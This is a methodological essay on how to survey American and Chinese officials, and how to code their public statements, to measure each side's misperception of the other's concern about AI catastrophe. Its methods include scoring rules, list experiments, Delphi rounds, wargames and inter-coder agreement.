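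Chinese officials should find it easier to guess what Americans think than to state their own views, since a guess reveals nothing about their own government. If so, the Chinese perception gap is easier to measure than the American one, because it requires only guesses from Chinese officials, while the American gap requires their own views.

Approval also affects how freely people answer. The first page of the questionnaire must show the license number, the approving authority and the approval number, so respondents know the authorities have seen the questions. The Chinese institution must protect respondents' privacy, but it must also keep records of its foreign-related surveys and accept inspections. The bureau's guide to permits, *行政许可事项实施规范*, provides for spot checks of institutions that have run such projects. A promise of anonymity is therefore more credible if the institution never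 records who gave which answers.

The partner also strongly influences the sample. In 2012 the same association chose the Chinese elites, contacted them and watched many of them fill in the forms. It would be better for one organization to draw the names and another to collect the answers, with a neutral team checking both, but few institutions may have both the license and the contacts. The 2004 rules leave one other route by exempting surveys in cooperation projects between the Chinese and foreign governments, which fall under separate regulations. If Washington and Beijing held official talks on AI, they could in principle agree to survey their own officials.

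### Former officials and advisers as substitutes

Serving officials are hard to recruit in the United States too. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, found mainly through staff lists of 102 think tanks and nongovernmental organizations. Of these, 213 had worked in government at some point, but only 15 were working there when surveyed. A study that needs more than a handful of officials will usually have to include former officials from the relevant posts, or academics who advise the current ones.

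Former officials know how their agency worked when they left, but AI has changed quickly. Someone who left an AI regulator in 2023 hasn't seen the internal evidence on later systems and no longer has to defend the agency's decisions. People who leave may also have disagreed with those who stayed. Advisers know what they told a ministry but not necessarily what it concluded.

Pew found that about half of the retired military officers thought the Obama administration wasn't tough enough on China, while about two-thirds or more of the serving officials thought its policy was about right. Retirement can't explain all of this difference, since the retirees had military careers and many of the officials were judging their own employer. But a researcher who used the retired officers to represent the government would have badly misjudged officials' views.

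Former officials do not always speak freely either. In the United States, many hope to return to government. Several of Cerny and Truex's interviewees said that people who wanted to serve in a future administration had to choose their words carefully, while those who did not were more critical in public. A survey should therefore ask former officials when they left and whether they expect to go back.

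Any error in the substitutes' answers becomes an error in the measured perception gap. Suppose an American official estimates that the median Chinese regulator would put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent. Former Chinese regulators give a median of 12 percent, so her gap appears to be −7 points. But if the median among serving regulators would be 5 percent, her estimate was correct. Researchers can check for this error by asking even a few serving regulators the same question. They can also ask former regulators what their successors would say, although those answers are second-order beliefs and could also be wrong.

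### Whether respondents say what they think

Even when a survey reaches the right people, they may not give their real views. Cerny and Truex tested this in Washington, where they had heard that professionals felt pressure to sound tough on China. Between August and October 2023, they sent up to three emails to each of 7,841 contacts. They told a random half of those who started the survey that their answers were anonymous. They told the other half that the researchers could see their answers, and required them to type in their names. Everyone then answered the same questions about China, so the two halves should differ if people change their answers to protect their reputations.

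In the full sample, people who had given their names leaned slightly more toward calling China an enemy, by 0.27 points on the scale, but the margin of error included zero. Cerny and Truex expected the effect to be strongest among junior staff, but the experiment did not support this.

Cerny and Truex did find an effect among the 108 respondents (22 percent) who said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. In this group, those who had given their names gave tougher answers to several questions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. For example, they were more likely to say that the United States must act quickly to contain China. The difference is substantial, but it rests on about 50 people in each condition, and Cerny and Truex describe the comparison as exploratory. The question about pressure also came at the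 end of the survey, so having to give a name could have influenced who answered yes.

More people dropped out when asked for their names, leaving about 222 respondents in the named group and 273 in the anonymous group. Cerny and Truex found that those who quit tended to have friendlier views of China. This could make the named group look tougher even if nobody changed an answer, although Cerny and Truex argue that the dropout should have made any effect harder to detect. Refusing to answer is also one way people protect their reputations, and researchers who count only completed forms will miss it.

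The 55 interviews Cerny and Truex held alongside the survey help explain the weak average result. Most interviewees felt able to say what they believed. The less hawkish ones tended to open with the threat from China and then argue for a moderate policy, rather than lie about their views. Cerny and Truex call this discourse mirroring. One interviewee guessed that colleagues exaggerated their toughness by about two points out of ten when talking about China in general, but not on specific issues. Of 75 written comments describing pressure, 60 described pressure to be tougher.

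Cerny and Truex suspect that professionals in Washington therefore think their community is more hawkish than it is. Only about a quarter of the respondents called the past policy of engagement with China a failure, and about a third thought China needed to be contained quickly. This is plausible, but Cerny and Truex could not test it because they did not ask respondents to estimate their colleagues' views. If they are right, Chinese analysts who rely on what Americans say in public would make the same mistake.

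The experiment has limits as a guide to AI surveys. It concerned China policy rather than AI, only 6.3 percent of those contacted took part, and the named group revealed their identities only to the researchers, a less frightening audience than an employer or a congressional committee. Of the questions on AI risk, the one about willingness to slow down is probably the most affected by this pressure in Washington, because an American who says she would advise a pause if China paused may worry about seeming naive about China. Repeating the experiment in China would be hard to justify because the researchers would be collecting names in records that the authorities can inspect.

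A list experiment protects respondents in a different way, because nobody has to say which statements they agree with. Researchers show people a list and ask only for a number:

> How many of these statements do you agree with?
> 1. Universities should train more engineers.
> 2. My workplace holds too many meetings.
> 3. Most translators will lose their jobs to AI by 2035.
> 4. Governments should spend less on space travel.
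> 5. An AI catastrophe is more likely than my employer publicly admits.

A random half of the respondents see only the first four statements. Suppose they agree with 1.9 on average, while those who see all five agree with 2.2. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, so about 30 percent of respondents agree with it. If a person answers "3", researchers can't tell for certain how she views her employer. Anyone who agrees with all five does reveal her view, so researchers choose the other four to be ordinary statements that few people would accept together.

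A list gives a less precise estimate than a direct question, because answers vary for reasons unrelated to the fifth statement, such as how people feel about meetings, and because only half the sample sees that statement. The table compares the 95 percent margins of error for the two methods, assuming that 30 percent truly agree and that the counts in each half have a standard deviation of 1.

| Total respondents | Direct question | List experiment |
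|---|---|---|
| 75 (the Chinese government group in 2012) | ±10 points | ±45 points |
| 495 (Cerny and Truex's sample) | ±4 points | ±18 points |
| 1,500 | ±2 points | ±10 points |

If a list experiment with 75 officials found that 30 percent agreed with a statement, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to three-quarters. Even with 495 respondents, the method would barely detect that people were hiding their views if 30 percent agreed privately and 10 percent said so when asked directly. It is therefore practical for surveys of AI authors, which can collect thousands of answers, but not for most surveys of officials. It also measures only the share who agree with a statement, so it can't collect respondents' probability estimates.

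Collecting less information may better protect the anonymity of officials in small samples. In a sample of 75, an official's agency, rank and age can be enough to identify her, even without her name. Researchers need some of those details to match the two countries' samples, but they can record a broad role instead of an exact post and leave out age.

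## Asking for the estimate and scoring it

Suppose 40 American officials and 40 Chinese regulators take part in a study. Each regulator states the probability that AI systems acting outside human control will kill at least 1 million people before 2050. The Americans then estimate what the regulators answered. Researchers can ask the Americans for this estimate in at least four ways, and the choice limits what they can calculate from the answers.

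| Format | Sample question for the Americans | What researchers compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Do Chinese regulators see a serious risk of such a catastrophe? Yes, no, or they are divided." | Nothing exact, unless the question defines "serious" and "divided" |
| Percentage | "What percentage of the Chinese regulators put the probability at 10 percent or more?" | The actual percentage |
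| Distribution | "Out of 100 Chinese regulators, how many would say less than 1 percent, 1 to 10 percent, 10 to 50 percent, or more than 50 percent?" | The whole spread of answers |
| One person | "We will draw one of the Chinese regulators at random. How likely is it that this person said 10 percent or more?" | That person's answer |

### What American experts say Beijing believes

Category questions are quick to answer, and specialists on China are used to them. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, that included several such questions for former US officials and China experts. The survey ran online from December 1 to 18, 2025, and drew 79 responses. Most respondents had more than 20 years of experience and knew Mandarin. The 17 questions covered overall relations,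 trade, diplomacy and military matters.

Some of these questions were about Beijing's beliefs. About half of the experts thought China saw the United States as a "strategic competitor," and almost as many chose "adversary." Only 5 percent chose a normal partner, and nobody chose a close one. On Taiwan, 24 percent said Beijing believes Washington might make major concessions in its policy, 53 percent said minor ones, and 10 percent said Beijing expects none. Sixty-eight percent agreed, somewhat or strongly, that China believes the United States is less committed to supporting and defending Taiwan than it was a year earlier.

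CSIS surveyed only American experts, so we can't check whether the 68 percent are right about Beijing by comparing their belief with Chinese answers. The figure is the share of American experts who hold a certain belief about China, not their estimate of how many Chinese officials hold the view. The result could be 100 percent whether every expert thought that 55 percent of Chinese officials had lost confidence in the American commitment or that 95 percent had.

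Even without a benchmark, disagreement among the experts suggests that some of them are mistaken. If Beijing has one settled view of the United States, about half of them chose the wrong category, whether the right one is "competitor" or "adversary." Chinese officials may instead be divided, but experts have little room to say so when asked what "China" thinks.

Researchers don't need Chinese respondents to check predictions of behavior. Thirteen percent of the experts expected the United States to keep its commitments under the autumn 2025 trade agreements and China not to, and nobody expected the reverse. Researchers can check most of those commitments against trade figures and published regulations, but they have no such record of beliefs.

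The survey report also equates 3 percent on one question with a single respondent, so at most about 40 people would have answered it. A study of officials should state the number of answers to each question, because each answer has a large effect on the results.

### People or chances

The percentage format fixes most of these problems. It works with any yes-or-no item, including whether a regulator is more worried than a character in a vignette. The distribution format gives researchers more information. They can use it to work out roughly where an American thinks the median regulator stands, as well as how many regulators she thinks are very worried. But it takes longer to fill in, and some people's numbers won't add up to 100.

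It can also confuse two kinds of spread. One American might be certain that the regulators are split, with half saying 1 percent and half saying 30 percent. Her colleague might be certain that they all agree, but not know whether they all say 1 percent or all say 30. If a form just asks them to spread 100 points over the possible answers, both may put 50 points on 1 percent and 50 on 30, even though she expects to meet both kinds of regulator at any negotiation and he expects to meet only one.

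Saeri and colleagues used such points for chances, asking each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely each was. A form about counterparts has to specify whether the points stand for people or for chances. An easy way to get both is to ask for a percentage of people and then for a range: "Give a low and a high figure such that you are 80 percent sure the true percentage lies between them." The woman who is certain of a split might answer 45 to 55, and her colleague 0 to 100.

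The question about one randomly drawn regulator can't separate these two Americans, since both should answer 50 percent. But many people find it easier to imagine a person than a percentage. Researchers can also add details about the regulator to see which ones change the answer. If an American says 20 percent for any regulator and 45 percent for one with a doctorate in computer science, she thinks Chinese regulators with that training are more likely to be worried, and the researchers can check whether they are.

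In all four formats, the order of the questions may affect the answer. An official who has just written down 10 percent as her own view may start from that number when she estimates someone else's. Researchers can ask a random half of the Americans for the estimate first and see whether it differs. (In the numerical formats, people who have no idea tend to drift toward 50 percent, which is a problem for the calculation of the gap.)

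### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

An official might write down something other than what she believes about the Chinese regulators because she wants to look tough or well informed, or because she doesn't bother to think. A scoring rule gives her a reason to report what she believes. The most common rule penalizes her by the squared difference between the probability she stated and the outcome. In the question about one randomly chosen regulator, the outcome is 1 if that person said 10 percent or more and 0 if not.

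Suppose she believes there is a 30 percent chance that the outcome will be 1.

| She says | Penalty if the outcome is 1 | Penalty if the outcome is 0 | Penalty she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The last column weights the two penalties by what she believes. For an answer of 30 percent, it is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. She does best by saying 30 percent, which is what she believes. In general, if she believes *p* and says *r*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her answer affects only the second term, which is zero only when she says exactly what she believes. A rule under which people do best by saying what they believe is called a proper scoring rule.

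Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper. If the researchers used the plain distance between the answer and the outcome, she would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 30 percent (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) and only 0.30 by saying zero. She would therefore do best to say she is certain the regulator is unworried, even though she isn't.

In the percentage format, a plain distance penalty doesn't push people to extremes, but it changes which number they should give. Suppose a respondent thinks the true share of worried regulators is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 60 percent. Her best answer is the mean, 30, under a squared penalty and the median, 20, under a plain distance penalty. Without a scoring rule, the researchers can't know whether she gave the mean or the median, and the 10-point difference is as large as some gaps they might hope to detect.

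Distributions need a scoring rule that also accounts for how far off an estimate is. Suppose every regulator gave a probability below 1 percent, but one American put all 100 points on "1 to 10 percent" and another put them all on "more than 50 percent." If researchers add up the squared errors in each category, the two Americans get the same penalty, although the first was nearly right. If researchers instead calculate running totals from the lowest category upward and add up the squared errors in those totals, the first American gets a smaller penalty.

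A single score is a poor measure of how well someone understands her counterparts. If 30 percent of the regulators are worried, an American who estimates exactly 30 percent still gets a penalty of 0.49 when the draw picks a worried regulator, while a colleague who estimates 60 percent gets only 0.16. Over many draws, though, the colleague does worse, with an average penalty of 0.30 compared with her 0.21. Researchers who have answers from all 40 regulators should therefore use all of them to measure accuracy, even if they use a single draw to decide a payment.

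The rule also rewards predicting what regulators *report*. If an American thinks Chinese regulators are privately worried but will hide it on the form, her best answer is a low one, and she will look as though she underestimates their concern. It helps to ask her both what the regulators answered and what they really think, though researchers can score only the first answer. A large difference between her two answers would show that she distrusts what the regulators reported, and that distrust itself matters for diplomacy.

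### Whether money makes estimates better

In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs* (2022), Carlson and Hill studied how accurately Americans judge each other's politics, a subject on which researchers had reported large misperceptions. They asked participants how likely it was that an individual held a certain political position, instead of asking for a general impression of a group, and paid more for more accurate answers. The errors were smaller on average than earlier studies had reported.

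If that difference comes from the method, a survey that found a large perception gap between Washington and Beijing might mostly be measuring careless answers. The comparison doesn't prove this, and it can't show how much the payment contributed, because the form of the question also differed from what was usual in earlier work. Americans also meet other Americans every day and see election results, whereas an official who has never met a Chinese regulator may have no better answer to give when she tries harder.

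The money at stake is also less than the maximum payment suggests. Suppose a participant earns $2 minus $2 times the penalty. If her belief is 30 percent, she expects $1.58 from reporting 30 percent and $1.50 from reporting 50 percent, so an answer that is 20 points off costs her 8 cents. Raising the maximum payment to $100 raises that cost to $4. A deputy assistant secretary is unlikely to care about $4, especially if she thinks a published finding that "China isn't worried" would help her agency's budget.

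A payment may still work because people infer from it that a correct answer exists and that someone will check theirs. If so, researchers could get much of the benefit without paying, by telling officials in advance that they will compare the estimates with real answers from China and by privately sending each official her own score. This may not work as well as cash, so researchers could test it on a few hundred academics before asking 40 officials, whose goodwill is limited.

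Many officials couldn't accept payment. Government ethics rules may forbid it, and a Chinese regulator who took money from an American university for answering questions about AI would be running a risk that $100 wouldn't justify. Donating the money to a charity of the participant's choice avoids some of these problems.

Offering a prize to the most accurate official would be worse than paying nothing, because it would reward exaggeration. Suppose there is one question, and every official believes there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator drawn will be worried. An official who answers zero beats everyone who honestly answers 30 if the regulator turns out to be unworried, which the officials think has a 70 percent chance of happening.

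Cash payments have the opposite fault, because they can push people who dislike gambling toward answering 50 percent. If the maximum is $100, a respondent who believes the probability is 30 percent gets either $51 or $91 for saying so, but a certain $75 for saying 50 percent. If she is cautious, she might take the $75. Researchers can avoid this by paying in chances to win one fixed prize. Answering 30 percent then gives her a 51 or 91 percent chance of winning, or 79 percent overall, compared with 75 percent for answering 50. Since she can only win or not win, caution gives her no reason to prefer the lower chance.

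### Estimating in rounds

Scoring rules reward people for reporting what they believe, while structured elicitation is meant to improve the belief itself by exposing people to each other's reasons. It usually begins with private estimates, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. The organizer then shows everyone all the estimates without names, and the participants discuss why the estimates differ. Each person privately makes a second estimate, and the organizer combines these into a single figure.

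Suppose five American experts estimate what percentage of Chinese regulators put the risk at 10 percent or more. One says 5 percent, thinking of officials who censor online content, and another says 60 percent, thinking of scientists on advisory committees. After they explain this, both move their estimates toward the middle.

| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 |
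| B | 10 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 25 | 30 |
| E | 60 | 40 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 24 | 24 |

If the true figure is 45 percent, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27 points before the discussion and 21 after it, but the group's median was off by 25 points both times. The range of estimates shrank from 55 points to 25, which makes the second round look much more convincing even though the median was no more accurate. Expert E's estimate was the closest at first and became even closer, but the median doesn't depend on how far above it her estimate lies.

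The Delphi method is a version of this in which participants work remotely and stay anonymous to each other. The 2025 study by Saeri and colleagues used it to rank 24 AI risks, with all discussion in writing. In September, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the risks and could add their reasons. In October, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, along with the unsigned reasons and summaries of them, and could revise their own ratings. In November, they saw the October results and could revise again. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 percent) completed all three rounds.

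Before the study began, six experts tried out the severity scale while thinking aloud. They helped show that the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was too low, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, but the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion, for example, had no category.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the team declared a consensus only if at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 percent fell exactly on it. The team set no consensus threshold for the severity of harm, where experts differed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

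A Delphi study of second-order beliefs would need a different question and separate American and Chinese panels. The experts in the 2025 study judged the risks, not each other's views of them. They formed one international panel, 79 percent of it from Europe or North America, and everyone saw the same feedback. If Americans and Chinese shared a panel and stated their own views in the first round, a histogram of the answers would reveal part of what each side was supposed to guess. The two panels should answer the same items at the same time, and the organizers should show each panel only its own side's estimates and reasons until the last round is over.

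The rule about expertise makes sense for a survey about viruses, but it should be dropped here too. An American official who knows little about China may still be in the meeting where her government decides whether to slow down, and her belief affects the decision whether or not it is well informed. A panel limited to people who feel qualified to judge Chinese opinion will show the best estimate available in Washington, which could be much better than the one policymakers use.

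The first round of estimates may be more useful than the last. Saeri and colleagues wanted the panel's most considered judgment, so they reported the experts' final estimates. Someone who wants to know what officials ordinarily believe should use their first private estimates, because taking part in the study changes their beliefs. The later rounds show how far those beliefs move when officials hear their colleagues' reasons. If the estimates improve a lot, the knowledge was already somewhere in the government but had not reached the people who needed it.

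Later forms in the 2025 study came with each person's previous answers already filled in. This saves busy people time, so researchers surveying officials may want to do the same. But an unchanged answer could then mean either that the person still believes the estimate or that they clicked "next" without thinking about it. A short question, such as "Did you reconsider this estimate?", would help distinguish the two.

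Running several rounds is difficult in China because the feedback for the second round consists of what participants wrote in the first, so researchers can't submit it for approval beforehand. If the authorities treated this feedback as a change to the survey, each round could take up to 30 working days longer. The Chinese panel might have to receive only numerical feedback, in a format approved at the start, and the American panel should then get the same so that the comparison is fair.

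### Unofficial dialogues

A dialogue between experts already brings both sides together, often with people who advise their governments. Before the opening session, the organizers could ask each participant to write down their own probability of catastrophe and their estimate of the other side's median answer. This would take ten minutes and produce all four quantities needed to measure a perception gap, and the benchmark would come from the same people whose views the other side had estimated. In the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, the participants have even compared their definitions of the main terms.

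If the organizers repeat the exercise at the end of the meeting, they can see what the participants learned. Suppose eight Americans estimate the Chinese median at 4 percent when it is 12, a gap of −8 points. Two days later they estimate 10 percent. If the Chinese median is still 12, the gap has shrunk to −2. But if the Chinese participants have become less worried and now say 7, the gap is +3, and the Americans now overestimate Chinese concern. The organizers should therefore collect both sides' own views again along with the estimates.

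People who attend such meetings tend to know the other side unusually well, so organizers should also give the same sheet to a few of each participant's colleagues who have never attended. If these colleagues misjudge the Chinese side much more than the participants do, the participants' knowledge isn't reaching them.

Participants may also use the sheet to send a message. A Chinese scientist who hopes the Americans will agree to a pause could write 90 percent when she believes 30. In a group of eight, that answer would raise the mean by 7.5 points, while the median might move little or not at all. Keeping the results from both delegations until the meeting ends would weaken the motive but not remove it, since each delegation may report home. An American think tank that handed out the sheet in Beijing would probably also need the approval China requires for foreign surveys.

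### Simulation exercises

In a simulation exercise, people play officials who face an invented crisis. These exercises are common in AI policy. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the American research organization has run hundreds of them on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It has run them with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Girven, writing for the RAND center that runs the exercises, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness," though Girven also treats the players' discussions, decisions and hesitations as data on how people reason under deep uncertainty.

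Several of these games have only an American side. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series describes the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players form a simulated committee of the National Security Council and advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents outside human control. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response. In Two Moonshots, another *Infinite Potential* scenario, a simulated national security adviser leads the players' discussion of an acute crisis for American national or economic security (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

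Such a game can show whether players' estimates of Chinese views change their advice, but not whether Americans understand Chinese officials, because no Chinese official takes part. Before the players give their advice, the organizers could have each write down how likely the Chinese leadership is to regard the AI agents as a danger to China too. They could also vary the belief by giving half of the groups a briefing paper in which the median Chinese regulator puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, and the other half a paper with a figure of 2 percent. If both sets of groups gave the same advice, an error of 18 points would be harmless in that crisis, even if it looked large in a survey.

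Players in a group influence each other, so a comparison like this has only one independent result per group. Twelve games with eight players each provide 12 results, not 96. Few organizations could run enough games to detect anything but a large effect, though RAND's total number of games suggests that RAND could. A two-player exercise such as RAND's Breakwater would need fewer people for the same number of results.

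Other exercises have a team for each country. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of one such game, Intelligence Rising, with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players learned how the moderator thought China would react, which might differ from how Beijing would actually react.

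When Americans play as the Chinese team, what they do shows how they imagine Chinese leaders, a second-order belief that a questionnaire might miss. A former official might write that Beijing is "somewhat concerned" about losing control of AI, then play China's president through three hours of planning and never mention the danger. That omission suggests that she doesn't expect the concern to influence what China does.

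But players also act to win, or make bold moves to keep the game interesting. If players are told in their written brief that China's leaders consider the risk of extinction unacceptable, a cautious Chinese team is following instructions. To separate players' beliefs from the game, organizers can ask each player afterwards how worried the leader they played was, and how worried the real leader is. They should use only the second answer as an estimate, and they still need real Chinese answers to score it.

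Chinese experts playing China would make the exercise more realistic, but their moves would not be a benchmark either. An expert who plays a minister gives her own estimate of how the minister would behave, and she may avoid moves that would embarrass her government if the record leaked.

A game can, however, produce its own benchmark for the beliefs that players form about each other. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, did this in a simulation where language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne wanted to know how far each leader trusted the enemy, what it supposed the enemy thought of it, and how well it judged this. The models could announce one intention and then do something else, and they generated some 760,000 words of reasoning. With human players, the organizers would stop the game before each move and have both sides privately write down how worried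 they are, how worried they think the opponent is, and what they expect the opponent to do. The organizers would then score each side's estimates against the opponent's own notes. Over ten moves, this would show whether the players' estimates improve and whether a broken promise makes them overcorrect. It would measure how well people judge an opponent in a game, which may be quite different from how well they judge a foreign ministry.

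Chinese officials are very hard to recruit, but a language model's answers would be an unreliable substitute for theirs. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames using language models should not inform policy at all without a documented safety case that others can audit, partly because the model's text determines both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. A more basic objection for measuring a perception gap is that a model playing a Chinese regulator bases its estimate on what people have written about Chinese regulators, much of it public statements and foreign commentary. American officials have read some of the same material, so their estimates could match the model's answers and both could be wrong in the same way.

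## Reading official statements

Officials who would never fill in a questionnaire still give speeches, issue rules and talk to reporters. Researchers can code these statements, which means sorting passages into fixed categories and counting how many fall into each. Because coding needs no respondents, it can cover past years and the top leaders whom surveys miss.

A government's statements about AI risk are evidence of its first-order beliefs, and only its statements about the other government's thinking are evidence of its second-order beliefs. Both can appear in the same speech, so it is easy to code the wrong one.

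A first-order example comes from *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), an address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Xi said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." A second-order example comes from *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), which reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of America's lead in AI. Bessent was describing what he thinks motivates Beijing, but he didn't indicate how worried he thinks Beijing is, since a government could want talks both because it is behind and because it is frightened.

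Accusations about a counterpart's conduct are easy to mistake for second-order statements, which are about its beliefs. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports Washington's complaint that China is making "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy what American AI models can do. China could make such attempts whether or not its officials fear where AI leads, so the accusation doesn't show what Washington thinks they believe about the risk.

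### From documents to codes

Researchers first need a rule for choosing texts that would give anyone who applied it the same set. For example, they could include every 2026 press briefing by the Chinese Foreign Ministry or the US State Department that mentions both AI and the other country. The set must include briefings in which nobody mentions catastrophe, so that researchers can measure how common such mentions are. Researchers should also choose texts in which governments discuss each other. Testimony to Congress may often describe a rival's thinking, but a national AI law seldom does.

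The next step is to rank the documents by authority. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts Chinese orders to officials into three levels: laws from the National People's Congress, regulations mostly from the State Council, and rules from ministries. Commentary on foreign affairs needs a different ranking. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes one by Michael Swaine, who also worked on the 2012 security surveys. Swaine ranked newspaper commentaries as "quasi-authoritative" if they were signed with pen names that sound like an institution, such as "Zhong Sheng" in the *People's Daily*, which sounds like "voice of China." He later demoted these articles, calling them at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source, so any count that had treated them as the government's view would have needed redoing.

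American statements have no comparable ranking, and a president's social media post can contradict an agency report from the same morning. A workable order might start with statutes and executive orders, followed by prepared speeches, then interviews and posts. Researchers should report each level separately whatever order they use, so that 500 commentaries don't outweigh one speech by a head of state.

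Researchers also have to decide what counts as one statement. If the unit is the whole document, Xi's speech, which is mostly about growth, cooperation and aid to poorer countries, counts the same as a speech entirely about losing control of AI. If the unit is the sentence, coders lose the context that shows who a word like "they" refers to. Sun and colleagues chose roughly paragraph-sized units, each containing one coherent signal. They used fixed rules and a language model to split 337,038 documents into 3.3 million pieces. People then checked 4,600 of them and found about 98 percent correctly divided.

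The codebook defines the categories. A short one for second-order statements might look like this, with invented examples.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Says the rival is concerned | "Beijing is as frightened of runaway AI as we are." |
| Says the rival is unconcerned | "The Americans don't believe these systems can escape control." |
| Says the rival is pretending | "Their talk of safety is a pretext for holding us back." |
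| Describes only the rival's conduct | "They steal our models." |
| Makes no claim about the rival | "AI must remain under human control." |

Borderline statements take the most work to code. In November 2026 Bessent described a new US-China dialogue on AI intended to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). His description suggests he thinks either side could misread the other, but it doesn't show what he thinks China believes, so it belongs in the last row. Statements that call a rival's concern a "pretext" are harder. An official who says this probably thinks the rival is unconcerned, and the codebook has to state whether coders may infer that.

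Each code also needs a subcode for the kind of risk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 on six risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. An American who cites the essay as proof that Beijing fears AI may be mistaking the minister's concern about subversion for a fear of extinction. The word "control" is as ambiguous as *anquan*. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the specialist Rebecca Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds Xi's phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*) more interesting because it probably refers to AI systems misbehaving.

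Two people then code every passage without seeing each other's answers. Ideally one comes from each country, since two Americans could misread a passage in the same way. Researchers can also replace country names with "Country A" and "Country B" to reduce the influence of what coders already think of Beijing or Washington, although the text will often reveal which country is which. After measuring how far the coders agree, the team discusses the disputed passages, has a third person decide any that remain, and adds each decision to the codebook as a rule. Sun and colleagues also allowed an "unsure" code as a last resort, which is better than forcing coders to guess.

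### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders, A and B, read 100 statements. Each marks 30 of them as "says the rival is unconcerned," and they agree on 80 of the 100.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Agreement of 80 percent sounds high, but two people who marked 30 percent of the statements at random would also agree quite often. Both would mark the same statement 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would leave it unmarked 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance alone gives 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

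kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows why 0.52 is mediocre. Of the 40 statements that at least one coder marked, both marked only 20. Yet each coder would report that officials called the rival unconcerned in 30 percent of statements, so nobody could tell from the totals that the coders disagreed.

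Percentage agreement is even more misleading for rare categories. If two coders each mark only 5 of 100 statements and never choose the same one, they still agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. Explicit claims about what the rival believes may well be this rare, so a study that reports only percentage agreement could hide a complete failure to find them.

Practice helps coders agree. Sun and colleagues had three specialists who read Chinese classify the instructions to officials in central directives, in batches of about 500 passages. Over three months of training, their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86 on a version of kappa for three coders. Given the reported chance agreement, that means raw agreement rose from about 82 to 93 percent.

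Some of what coders learn in training is not written in the codebook, however. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for deciding when European leaders claim credit or shift blame after summits. Independent coders who had only the published codebook scored about 0.43, while the original team had scored 0.78 on a related measure after several rounds of training. An American team and a Chinese team using the same codebook could therefore produce different results just because they trained separately.

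### Coding with language models

A language model can code far more text than two people can. Sun and colleagues used one to label 2.6 million paragraphs. They compared several methods on the basic task of deciding whether a paragraph tells officials to do something, forbids something, or does neither. With instructions alone, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached a kappa of 0.62 with the human experts. A few examples raised this to 0.69, and further training on passages the experts had labeled raised it to 0.84. Today's models may need less help, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

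In a harder task, the trained model had to sort the positive instructions into four types, and it mostly confused open encouragement of flexibility with deliberate vagueness. A model could easily make the same kind of mistake with second-order statements. If a spokesperson complains about "certain countries" that don't take AI risk seriously, the model has to infer whether the spokesperson means the United States.

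Researchers can see how such errors affect a count by comparing the model's codes with human ones in a table called a confusion matrix. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for prompts that people typed into AI systems. The model labeled 92.3 percent of the prompts that human coders considered political as political, but it also gave that label to 20.7 percent of the others. Overall, humans labeled 43 percent of the table's 3,000 prompts political, and the model labeled 51 percent political.

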